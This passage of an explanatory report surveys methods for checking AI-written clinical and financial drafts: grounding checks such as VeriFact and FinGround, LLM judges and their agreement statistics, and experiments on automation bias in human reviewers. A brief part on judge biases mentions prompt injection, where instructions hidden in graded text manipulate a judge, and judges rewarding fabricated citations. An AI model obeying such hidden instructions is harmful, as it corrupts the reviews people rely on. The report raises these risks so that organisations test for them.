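VeriFact, a system from Stanford, also reads the patient's notes (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025). A Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters rewrites both the draft and the notes as simple statements. For each statement in the draft, search software retrieves up to 50 related statements from the notes. The model then labels the draft's statement as supported, not supported or not addressed. One AI-written summary stated that doctors had intubated a man because of worsening septic shock. According to the notes, they had intubated him for a procedure, so VeriFact labelled the statement "not supported".

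VeriFact was tested on the intensive-care records of 100 patients from a Boston hospital. Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority label served as the reference. On AI-written summaries, VeriFact matched the majority label for 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of single claims. HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) gives 93.2% for the version of the study published in NEJM AI. That version also covers judges from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, according to the data release, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026).

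Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at this task, because clinicians agreed with each other on only 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of claims. This comparison favors VeriFact, because two clinicians disagree whenever either makes a mistake, whereas the majority label that VeriFact had to match contains fewer mistakes. If two clinicians are each right about 92% of the time and err independently, they agree about 85% of the time. Similarly, 88.5% agreement implies that each is right about 94% of the time. By this rough estimate, VeriFact is as good as one clinician on sentences and somewhat worse on single claims. It would still be useful at that level because fatigue doesn't affect it.

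Agreement is also a poor measure of missed errors. If nine statements in ten are supported, a check that approved everything would agree with clinicians 90% of the time. The clinicians' labels are also least reliable for claims that may be unsupported, where the check matters most. When at least one of the three clinicians labelled a claim in an AI-written summary "not supported", average agreement was 34%, about what would result if one clinician in every group of three disagreed with the other two. Selecting claims this way inevitably lowers agreement somewhat, but if the errors had been clear-cut, many of the verdicts would have been unanimous.

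Each step can also go wrong by itself:

- **Splitting.** One summary listed several tests that together had found no heart, lung or eye-socket infection. The software turned this into the claim that an ultrasound of the heart showed no infection around the eye.
- **Retrieval.** With only five retrieved statements per claim, agreement on single claims was 70.9% in a setup that reached 88.8% with fifty.
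- **Judgement.** The model rejected a claim that a sleeping pill had caused a patient's confusion when the evidence appeared in order of relevance, and accepted it when the same evidence appeared in order of time.

A draft can overstate a diagnosis that is in the record, for example by saying "pneumonia" where the doctor wrote "possible pneumonia". The checking prompt in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) therefore treats certainty as part of the claim and counts such a mismatch as a contradiction. Negative statements are hard to check because notes seldom list everything a patient doesn't have. *VERGE* (2026), which extracts symptoms of bowel cancer from notes, accepts a negative claim unless it finds text asserting the opposite. This avoids many false alarms, but "no rectal bleeding" will also pass if nobody asked the patient about it.

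Some flagged statements are true but poorly supported. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether current models could back up clinical claims with exact quotations from guidelines. In 87–98% of cases where the quotations left part of a claim unsupported, it found wording for the missing part elsewhere in the text the model had read (94% for GPT-5.4 and 92% for Claude Opus 5). A reviewer who treats every such flag as a false claim will waste a lot of time. A second search of the text before routing could remove many of these flags.

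The check can also flag a nurse's edits. VeriFact did worse on summaries written by clinicians, who knew things from the bedside that weren't in the notes. Even with its two negative labels merged, it matched the reference on only 79.2% of the claims in those summaries. If the nurse adds something the patient told her by phone, the check may flag it, even though it may be the most valuable information in the reply.

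### Checking figures against filings

Software can check many claims in financial text by recalculating them. Suppose a credit memo gives a company's gross margin as 64%, but the annual report lists revenue of $500 million and cost of goods sold of $190 million. A language model may accept the memo's figure because it sounds right and the report discusses margins. A program computes (500 − 190) / 500 = 62% and flags the memo's figure as an error.

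In *FinGround*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) built this into a system that answers questions about company filings. It sorts claims into six types, such as numerical, regulatory and computational. For a computational claim, it picks one of 47 formulas, finds the inputs in the filing's tables, and repeats the calculation, allowing a 0.5% difference for rounding. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-4o's labels does most of the other checking.

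Three financial experts labelled 1,200 answers by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 claim by claim. FinGround missed 9.8% of the faulty claims, and 7.3% of its flags were wrong. SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether repeated answers agree, missed 23.5%, and 30.6% of its flags were wrong. FinGround missed 28.6% of wrong figures that were within 5% of the true value, such as the memo's 64%. Just over half of its false alarms involved hedged wording such as "approximately", and nearly a third involved figures that a company had later restated.

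FinGround can also rewrite the claims it flags, but 4.1% of the rewritten claims contained a new error, so in a review pipeline it seems safer to show the flag to a person. Twenty-four analysts tried the system for four weeks on 1,847 queries and reported 27 errors that it had missed. More than half were calculations whose inputs the search had not retrieved. The trial had no control group, and the count included only the misses that analysts noticed.

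A simpler method is to measure the share of an answer's three-word sequences that also occur in the source. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) tested this on 15,443 pairs of faithful and false answers about US company filings from a benchmark called PHANTOM. The median share was 55% for faithful answers and 34% for false ones. But a quarter of the faithful answers scored 15% or lower, below most false answers, because they paraphrased the filing. A threshold on word overlap would send many faithful paraphrases to a reviewer and release false answers that reuse the filing's wording.

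The same study generated 4,086 usable test answers with nine kinds of error and had a language model look for the errors. The model classified 80.2% of the answers correctly, but its miss rate ranged from 5.3% to 46.8% depending on the kind of error. It missed large rewrites more often than small edits, unlike FinGround, which had trouble with near-correct figures. A bank would therefore have to test its check on the kinds of error in its own drafts. A revised prompt raised accuracy to 95.6%, but it included the correct answer, which a live pipeline doesn't have.

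### Testing for omissions

Scoring a draft by checking its claims can reward omissions, because a short, vague text contains fewer claims that could fail. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) addresses this for hospital summaries by scoring both how much a summary covers and whether the record supports it.

Another remedy is to run the check in both directions. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) measures what share of the new note's facts the original supports, and what share of the original's facts the new note retains. If an AI version of a 40-fact note states 20 of the facts correctly and adds nothing, it scores 100% on the first measure and 50% on the second. That 50% is a bad result for a rephrased note but may be fine for a summary, which is meant to leave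 things out, so somebody has to decide which facts are essential.

In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, clinicians choose the key facts of each case, and several language models vote on whether the summary includes them. The vote agreed with a panel of seven physicians at a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This method works well for testing a system on a few hundred cases, but it is less practical for selecting drafts in daily use because listing the key facts of each case is already much of the work of writing the summary.

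### When the record is wrong

A grounding check treats its source as true. Chung and colleagues point out that patient records contain misdiagnoses, misunderstandings and outdated text that staff have copied forward. Even after a doctor writes a new note correcting an error, the old note stays in the record, and the search may retrieve it as evidence. For a new patient whose records haven't arrived, the check will label many true statements as "not addressed".

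AI-written notes can make this worse. If a clinician signs a note that states a possible diagnosis as definite, the next model treats the diagnosis as fact, and a grounding check will count that model's claims about it as supported. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* examines how overstated diagnoses and needless text from one model affect the models that read the notes later. A clinic could limit the damage by labeling model-written statements and not accepting them as the only evidence for a new claim.

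Company filings also change. When two conflict, FinGround uses the most recent and flags the conflict, which is a sensible default for restated accounts. Data extracted from filings by software is less reliable. Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark in which adding noisy extracted facts to the evidence weakened most detectors, sometimes drastically, because LLM judges gave more weight to the tidy extracted facts than to the text of the filing.

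Combining scores does not solve this problem, because an output that relies on an error in the record can score well on all of them. To find such errors, the clinic needs another source, such as pharmacy dispensing data. In the ibuprofen case, it could also ask the patient whether she takes a blood thinner.

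## Language models as judges of answers

An LLM judge can grade qualities of a reply that can't be checked against records. Pharmacy data might show that a patient takes a blood thinner, but not whether the reply answers her question, is clear enough for her to follow, or explains when she should seek help. The judge can also catch an omission, provided its rubric lists the missing item. Its grades depend on the rubric's wording and the model used, so an organisation has to compare them with experts' grades before relying on them.

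### Building a judge

The organisation first decides what kind of verdict it needs. A judge can grade one text against a rubric, choose the better of two texts, compare a text with a reference answer, or attach a safety label. Most pipelines produce a single draft of each message, so they need grades or labels.

Writing the rubric takes a lot of expert work. For HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI published in 2025, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). Each criterion carries points, which are negative for errors and unsafe advice. A response's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the highest possible total.

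A clinic can't ask physicians to write criteria for every message it receives, so *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) condenses some of HealthBench's criteria into 29 general ones, such as staying faithful to the available evidence. Software grouped similar criteria, and experts revised the groups. For each new question, a language model selects the general criteria that apply. Its selections matched human-written rubrics 83% of the time, so it will sometimes omit a criterion that matters. Yang and colleagues used the criteria to train and prompt models, then graded the models' answers with the physicians' original rubrics. They did not test Health-SCORE as a filter for drafts.

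Borrowed rubrics can also be wrong for local practice. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japan, for instance by replacing foreign emergency numbers and American blood-pressure categories. Compared with a plain translation, the adapted rubrics reversed the judge's verdict on 17.7% of the criteria that had changed, while grading again reversed 7.3%. The ranking of 18 models stayed much the same, so a hospital could see plausible average scores even though the judge was marking individual replies by another country's rules.

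The judge's prompt contains the rubric, the patient's message, the draft and any evidence the judge should use. It often includes a few graded examples and usually specifies a fixed output format that software can read. More detailed instructions don't always help. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), where GPT-4o graded long answers to clinical questions, detailed instructions could improve its agreement with experts on correctness, but shorter ones worked better for judging relevance.

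The organisation can run the judge several times or combine different judges, although only 18 of the 134 studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* combined judgements in this way. Experts then grade a sample of the same drafts, preferably without seeing the judge's scores. The review also suggests a silent trial, in which the judge grades live cases but its scores have no effect.

### From rubric to routing decision

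Suppose the clinic writes five criteria for replies about painkillers and gives more points to those that protect the patient from harm. Two criteria are compulsory. The judge grades the original ibuprofen reply and a second draft, which warns against combining ibuprofen with blood thinners but is rather curt:

| Criterion | Points | Compulsory | Original reply | Curt reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
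| Answers the question | 2 | No | Met | Met |
| Keeps the dose within limits | 5 | Yes | Met | Met |
| Asks or warns about blood thinners and other risky combinations | 5 | Yes | Not met | Met |
| Explains when to stop or seek help | 3 | No | Met | Met |
| Uses plain, polite language | 1 | No | Met | Not met |
| **Score** | 16 | | 11/16 = 69% | 15/16 = 94% |
| **Decision at a threshold of 85%** | | | Nurse reviews | Release |

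If every criterion counted equally, both replies would score 80%, though one could cause serious bleeding and the other is merely brusque. Weighting separates them here, but it can fail in a longer rubric. If the clinic added 20 points for style and layout and the original reply earned them all, its score would rise to 31/36, or 86%, and pass the threshold, although the compulsory criterion would still send it to the nurse.

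*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar design. It weights questions from 1 to 5 by clinical severity and grades absolute contraindications, such as codeine for children, as either safe or unsafe. It uses graded scores for matters that need more judgement, such as adjusting a dose for kidney disease.

The judge may give different verdicts when it scores the same draft more than once. It might twice accept "stop if your stomach hurts" as a sufficient warning and reject it once, in which case a majority vote would release the draft unchanged. It is safer to send the draft to the nurse if it fails a compulsory criterion in any run, and the clinic can reword the criterion if this happens often. The nurse can use the failed criterion to decide what to ask the patient.

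### How 95% agreement can hide a bad judge

The simplest measure of a judge is percentage agreement, the share of drafts on which it gives the same verdict as an expert. Suppose experts label 1,000 replies and find 50 of them dangerous. The clinic compares two judges with a rule that approves everything:

| | Approve everything | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous replies flagged | 0 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
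| Safe replies flagged | 0 of 950 | 10 of 950 | 45 of 950 |
| Agreement with experts | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Score recall | 0% | 20% | 90% |

Judge A misses 40 of the 50 dangerous replies, yet its agreement is the same as Judge B's.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

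Experts call 95% of the replies safe, and Judge A calls 98% safe. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would still agree on 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 93.2% of replies. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.932) / (1 − 0.932) = 0.26.

Kappa counts a missed danger and a false alarm equally, so the clinic also needs to know recall. Kappa is also uninformative when errors are very rare. In *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery*, two human evaluators put all 120 chatbot responses in the same category for diagnosis, so kappa could not be calculated even though they agreed perfectly. For harmful recommendations, kappa was 1, but this was based on a single harmful response.

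Scales with several grades need *weighted kappa*, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed penalty to the penalty expected by chance. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of the difference between the two grades, so confusing a 1 with a 5 is penalised 16 times as heavily as confusing a 1 with a 2.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, used this measure in a study of whether chatbots give less useful answers to people who phrase medical questions in simple language. GPT-5.4-mini graded the responses from 1 (best) to 5, with a checklist of the content each answer needed. People graded a sample of 230:

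| Quality | Exact agreement | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of medical substance | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 |
| Completeness | 82.6% | 100% | 0.82 |
| Practical guidance | 72.8% | 99.6% | 0.77 |
| Evasion | 100% | 100% | Not reported |
| Excessive disclaimers | 100% | 100% | Not reported |

The last two rows have the best figures but are the least informative, because almost every response got the same grade. Agreement within one point is also easy here, since the chatbots' average grades for the other three qualities were all between 2.2 and 3.0. Xu and colleagues had two medically trained annotators, rather than the judge, grade factual accuracy, and they gave all 230 responses the best grade. The study therefore supports using the judge to grade completeness, but it can't show whether the judge would detect factual errors such as a wrong dose.

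### Evidence from healthcare

Many researchers use LLM judges in medicine without checking them much. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, examined 49 studies from 2023 to early 2026:

| What the studies checked | Studies out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Anything that involved human experts | 36 |
| Any kind of bias | 13 |
| Effect of answer order | 3 |
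| Preference for the judge's own model family | 2 |
| Effect of length | 1 |
| Demographic bias | 1 |
| Whether the judge separates minor errors from life-threatening ones | 0 |
| Stability over time | 0 |
| Whether the judge takes the individual patient's context into account | 0 |

Studies that involved experts used a median of three. Only one of the 49 judges was in production use. Inattention to patient context matters most for the ibuprofen reply, which would be good advice for most people but is dangerous for this patient.

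Li and colleagues propose MedJUDGE, a framework that sets stricter requirements as clinical risk rises. The lowest tier covers research and teaching. In the middle tier, a person must verify the text before anyone uses it in care. The highest tier covers judges whose verdicts directly affect care. A judge that releases replies about medicines without a person reading them first would belong there, and would need validation at several institutions, continuous monitoring and a total error rate below 5%. Nobody has yet validated these proposed limits across clinical tasks.

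When researchers do compare judges with experts, the results are often good. The larger review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, collected these figures:

| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 13 | 66–96% | 83% |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation of scores | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

Judges tended to do better on narrow tasks with clear rubrics than on open-ended ones such as counselling. Measured agreement also depends heavily on which expert reference is used. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. Another judge had a kappa of 0.78 on ordinary medical concepts and 0.24 on concepts that researchers had altered. The lower kappa is worrying for a review pipeline, where the judge is mainly there to detect errors.

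HealthBench provides one of the largest comparisons of model graders with physicians. It uses *macro F1*, which measures how accurately a grader identifies met and unmet criteria, giving both verdicts equal weight. Perfect agreement scores 1. Since physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, a grader that always answered "met" would score about 0.44. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports a score of 0.709 for HealthBench's own grader, GPT-4.1. The grader agreed with the physicians about as closely as they agreed with each other. In *MeditronFO* (2026), the smaller open model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 on the same data, compared with 0.672 for the physicians.

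Two judges that agree with physicians about equally well can still give quite different scores. *MeditronFO* compared Gemma's grades for one chatbot with OpenAI's published grades. Gemma's were 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark and 11.6 points higher on its hardest questions, but 6.4 points lower on criteria that several physicians had agreed on. No single correction can fix differences in both directions, so anyone who replaces or updates the judge has to reset the routing threshold.

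Researchers in Wisconsin and elsewhere developed PDSQI-9, a rubric for rating summaries of patient records on nine qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness, usefulness and freedom from stigmatising language. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), seven physicians completed 779 evaluations of 200 summaries. Each evaluation took about ten minutes because the physician had to read the original notes, which were typically 3,000 words long. That is five times as long as the invented hospital group's selective review, which takes two minutes per draft.

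The physicians' scores had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.867. An ICC near 1 means that differences in scores come mainly from the summaries rather than the raters. However, this figure is for the physicians' combined scores, and by the standard conversion, one physician's scores would have a reliability of only about 0.5. The researchers had also instructed models to put errors in some of the summaries, and large differences in quality make it easier for raters to agree.

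*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* gave LLM judges the same rubric as the human evaluators. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini with five graded examples in its prompt, reached an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.818 with the humans. That figure compares the median of seven runs of the judge with the median of seven evaluators, so agreement would likely be lower if a clinic ran its judge once and compared it with one nurse.

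### Evidence from finance

The evidence in finance is thinner, and much of the guidance comes from practitioners' experience. Payzun and colleagues at the consultancy Prometeia argue that banks should not approve a system just because its model scores well on benchmarks. A benchmark consists of fixed questions, while a bank's software also has to retrieve the right documents, refer uncertain cases to staff and keep working after a vendor's update. They accept LLM judges as one source of evidence if the bank keeps the judge's version fixed, writes an explicit rubric, uses several different judges where possible and calibrates them against experts' grades.

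They also recommend sending answers to expert review when judges disagree strongly, instead of just averaging the scores. Suppose three judges grade the bank's suspicious-activity narrative 5, 5 and 1. The average of 3.7 looks acceptable, but the third judge may be the only one that detected that the owner's explanation is missing. For the same reason, they recommend reporting the worst failures and the results for each category alongside the overall score. They argue from experience, and the paper does not measure how much any of the controls helps.

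A few studies have compared judges with financial experts. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) asked three professionals with five to ten years' experience to check a tenth of the cases in each of 21 tasks, and reports kappas of 0.64–0.84 across four judges. *Fund2Persona* (2026), which simulates financial advisers, recruited five finance professionals and ten people with investment experience. Its judges preferred the same advice as these evaluators 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. For market commentary, they chose the same best text 52.7% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Corrected for chance in the same way as kappa, these results are about 0.57 and 0.41.

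*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) used expert grades to choose a judge for AI-written investment reports. Eight specialists graded qualities such as depth of analysis and the soundness of assumptions, and GPT-5 matched their grades better than Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 did. A bank could choose a judge for its credit memos the same way. It would also have to test the judge on memos with known errors, because agreement with experts on which report is deeper or which advice is preferable doesn't show how many false statements the judge would miss.

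### Biases and remedies

LLM judges can respond to features of a text that have little to do with its quality. When they compare two texts, they may favour the one presented first. The usual remedy is to run the comparison in both orders and accept the result only if the same text wins both times. This bias hardly affects a pipeline that grades one draft at a time, but it matters when a clinic uses a judge to choose between two vendors. MedJUDGE requires scores to change by less than 5% when the order is changed.

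Length is a more common problem for review pipelines. Judges often prefer longer texts, and a long reply has more chances to meet a rubric's criteria even if the patient stops reading halfway through. An organisation can add a criterion for conciseness or adjust the score for length. HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians' questions, adjusts for length, and *InclusionMed* (2026) reports its results with that adjustment. MedJUDGE's test is whether the correlation between length and score stays below 0.2 for texts of similar quality, which would mean that length explains less than 4% of the variation in scores.

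Judges may also favour text from their own model family. Hiding which model wrote a text and using a judge from another company help limit this, although judges from different companies still miss many of the same errors. Xu and colleagues had a GPT judge grade GPT-5.4 alongside four other companies' models, so they compared the judge's agreement with human graders across model families. They found no sign that it favoured GPT-5.4. Other organisations can repeat this check with the human grades they have already collected.

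Fluent or polite writing can also raise a grade. Payzun and colleagues recommend checking facts separately from style, because a judge may reward a confident citation to a source that doesn't exist. Judges can also be too lenient. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* describes a judge that marked medical students' exams generously until it was explicitly told to be strict. Another judge became less accurate and more expensive to run when it moved from English to Kinyarwanda.

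Someone may manipulate the judge, for example by hiding instructions in the text it grades. Li and colleagues cite attacks on general-purpose judges that succeeded more than 90% of the time. A bank has particular reason to test for this, because its drafts may quote documents that customers supplied.

Few medical studies have tested for the biases, so there is little evidence that these remedies work on clinical text. A clinic or bank should therefore measure each bias on its own drafts before and after applying a remedy.

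### When the experts disagree

A model judge can't agree with every expert when the experts disagree with each other. The two physicians who graded responses for Hisada and colleagues gave the same verdict on 75.6% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.51. In HealthBench, physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Nearly all of those cases had two graders, so any verdict the judge gives contradicts one of them, and even an ideal judge would disagree with about 11% of the physicians' individual verdicts. A clinic therefore couldn't use such verdicts to show that its judge meets MedJUDGE's 5% limit.

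Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between individual physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench's verdicts, so replacing a few unusually strict or lenient physicians would hardly make the verdicts more consistent. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad responses and split on borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. A clinic may therefore get somewhat more consistent labels by giving its experts the full record, although missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

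Some researchers argue that LLM judges are already more consistent than people. In MedHELM, a benchmark of medical tasks, a panel of LLM judges reached an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.47 with clinicians, who reached 0.43 with each other. Gemma's small lead over the physicians on HealthBench also supports this view. In the PDSQI-9 tests, replacing one of the human evaluators with the LLM judge did not significantly change the group's reliability. A judge can also regrade old drafts when the rubric changes, which would take physicians ten minutes per draft.

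These are good reasons to use judges for work that physicians would otherwise rush or skip, but weaker reasons to let a judge release drafts on its own. An ICC of 0.47 is low even if clinicians do no better. A judge that consistently overlooks blood thinners will do so in every message it grades, while a second nurse might catch what the first one missed. Judges are also not perfectly consistent. Even in Hisada and colleagues' study, 7.3% of verdicts changed when the judge graded again.

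Experts can settle some disagreements by discussing the cases and agreeing on a final label. To test whether the judge catches dangerous errors, the clinic can plant errors ranging from a wrong appointment time to a fatal dose. A bank can test its investigators with planted errors too. The clinic's test would expose Judge A immediately, whatever its percentage agreement, but none of the 49 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed had tested a judge across the range from minor to life-threatening errors.

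## Experiments on how well reviewers catch errors

Researchers have also tested human reviewers by planting errors. In the experiment most like the clinic's situation, physicians corrected about a third of the faulty replies, the same detection rate as in the invented hospital group's 45-second reviews.

### Patient messages

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, published by Joshua Biro and colleagues in 2025, reports an experiment with 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington. The physicians read 18 patient messages with AI-generated draft replies and edited the replies as they saw fit. Four of the drafts contained a significant error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors as a typo in a medicine's name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure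 to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the 20 physicians missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts on average, and only one corrected all four. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 physicians failed to deal with each error adequately. Seven to nine sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four edited each draft without fixing the error. A clinic that counts every edited draft as properly checked would overestimate its detection rate.

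In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them and 75% considered them safe to use. Reviewers who don't notice an error have no reason to lower their opinion of the software, so their satisfaction is poor evidence of how well they check its output.

Each of the four errors got past most of the 20 physicians, so the simulation is convincing evidence that practising physicians miss serious errors. It is too small to establish how often they do. Five of the 20 caught the ketoacidosis error, which is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 9% to 49% among similar physicians. Four errors are also a tiny sample of the mistakes a language model can make. The physicians may have been less careful because no real patients were involved. The simulation also didn't include replies written without a draft for comparison, so some of the physicians who missed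 the ketoacidosis might have missed it on their own.

In an older study, published in 2024, Shan Chen and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital system, compared what the same doctors wrote with and without a draft. They had GPT-4 invent 100 cancer patients, each with a question. Six radiation oncologists answered the questions themselves and later edited GPT-4's answers, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. If sent unedited, 7.1% of GPT-4's answers could have put the patient at risk, and 0.6% could have put the patient at risk of death. The risky answers usually did not urge the patient to get medical care immediately.

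The edited answers were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to the answers the oncologists wrote themselves. This may be partly because the oncologists valued the extra educational material. But if reviewers mostly keep the structure of a draft, they may also keep its omissions. A nurse who answers the ibuprofen question from scratch might think of blood thinners first, but if she starts from a fluent paragraph about doses and food, she may only check what is there. GPT-4 is long out of date, but this part of the result is about how people edit.

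### What doctors change in a draft

In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) examined the editing itself more closely. Nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. They answered each question three times, once by writing from scratch, once by editing a GPT-4o draft directly, and once by telling the model what to change. Two colleagues then rated all 432 answers without knowing how each had been written.

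| | From scratch | Direct editing | Editing by instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Share of drafts changed | – | 24% | 35% |
| Average time if the draft was changed | – | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |

These averages imply that, when editing directly, the doctors spent about 21 seconds on a draft they left unchanged. The drafts were around 350 characters long, so this was enough time to read one but not to look anything up.

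Most changes had little to do with errors. The researchers counted 63 deletions and 43 additions, but only 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous content. Some corrections mattered, such as one to a draft that told patients to fast for six hours before surgery. That suits general anaesthesia, but most cataract patients get a local anaesthetic and need to fast for only two hours. Doctors left other questionable advice in. One would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair but kept the draft's one week because it was "not completely wrong". The edit rate therefore partly measures how much doctors dislike long-winded text, and hospitals that use it to monitor reviewers should take this into account.

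In five cases the model misapplied a doctor's editing instruction, for example by deleting the second sentence when the doctor had asked it to delete the third. The screen showed additions in green and deletions in red, which helped the doctors notice these mistakes.

Answers written from scratch received twice as many harmful ratings as directly edited drafts. They were much shorter, at about 90 characters, and some left out things the patient needed to know. So the drafts seem to have made the answers safer even though the doctors let some questionable advice through. It is unclear how much the editing contributed, because nobody rated the drafts before the doctors edited them. The researchers also planted no errors, so the study doesn't measure what share of errors the doctors caught.

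### Automation bias

Reviewers may miss an error because they lack the knowledge to catch it or because the machine's output swayed them. Only the second is automation bias. Researchers first described it in aviation, where pilots with automated guidance sometimes stopped looking for other evidence. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. A nurse who approves a draft recommending ibuprofen, even though she has a cardiologist's letter advising against it open, makes an error of commission. If she doesn't check for drug interactions because the draft mentions none, she makes an error of omission. High workload, complex tasks, time pressure and trust in the system make the bias more likely.

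It also occurs outside the laboratory. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. Ten percent led to unnecessary treatment with drugs for heart rhythm or clotting.

For language models, the most direct test is a randomised trial by Ihsan Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In summer 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. Half the physicians saw the original recommendations, and the other half saw a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into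 three of the six.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The averages cover all six cases, although the advice differed in only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the second group got the first diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. By this rough estimate, the physicians resisted most of the errors. But they had more than 12 minutes per case, far longer than people spend on a patient message, and they didn't have to look at the advice.

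In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the trial had no untrained group. The trial therefore shows that training did not prevent the effect, but not whether training reduced it.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known experiment from before hospitals used language models. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and graded them on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

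| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Sánchez cautions against applying these figures to practice. The AI was simulated, its 30% error rate was far higher than that of real systems, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

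Both experiments also compare wrong advice with right advice. Part of the drop may reflect the loss of good help instead of harm from bad advice. Other researchers have compared wrong advice with no advice, which isolates the harm:

| Task | Measure | Without AI | With wrong AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans on which AI falsely reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers | Rated unremarkable | 63% | 23% |
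| The same scans, very experienced readers | Rated unremarkable | 63% | 63% |
| Breast cancers that AI missed | Median share detected | 71% | 39% |
| Simulated consultations in which AI was wrong | First diagnosis differs from AI's | 61% | 44% |

The aneurysm figures come from *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers interpreted 20 scans with and without AI. Sánchez describes the breast-cancer experiment, in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases while a device tracked their eyes. The breast-cancer experiment is the closest of these to the ibuprofen reply, because the software's error was an omission rather than a false statement. When the software failed to mark a cancer, the readers missed more cancers than they did unaided. A grounding check that flags nothing could have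 the same effect on a nurse.

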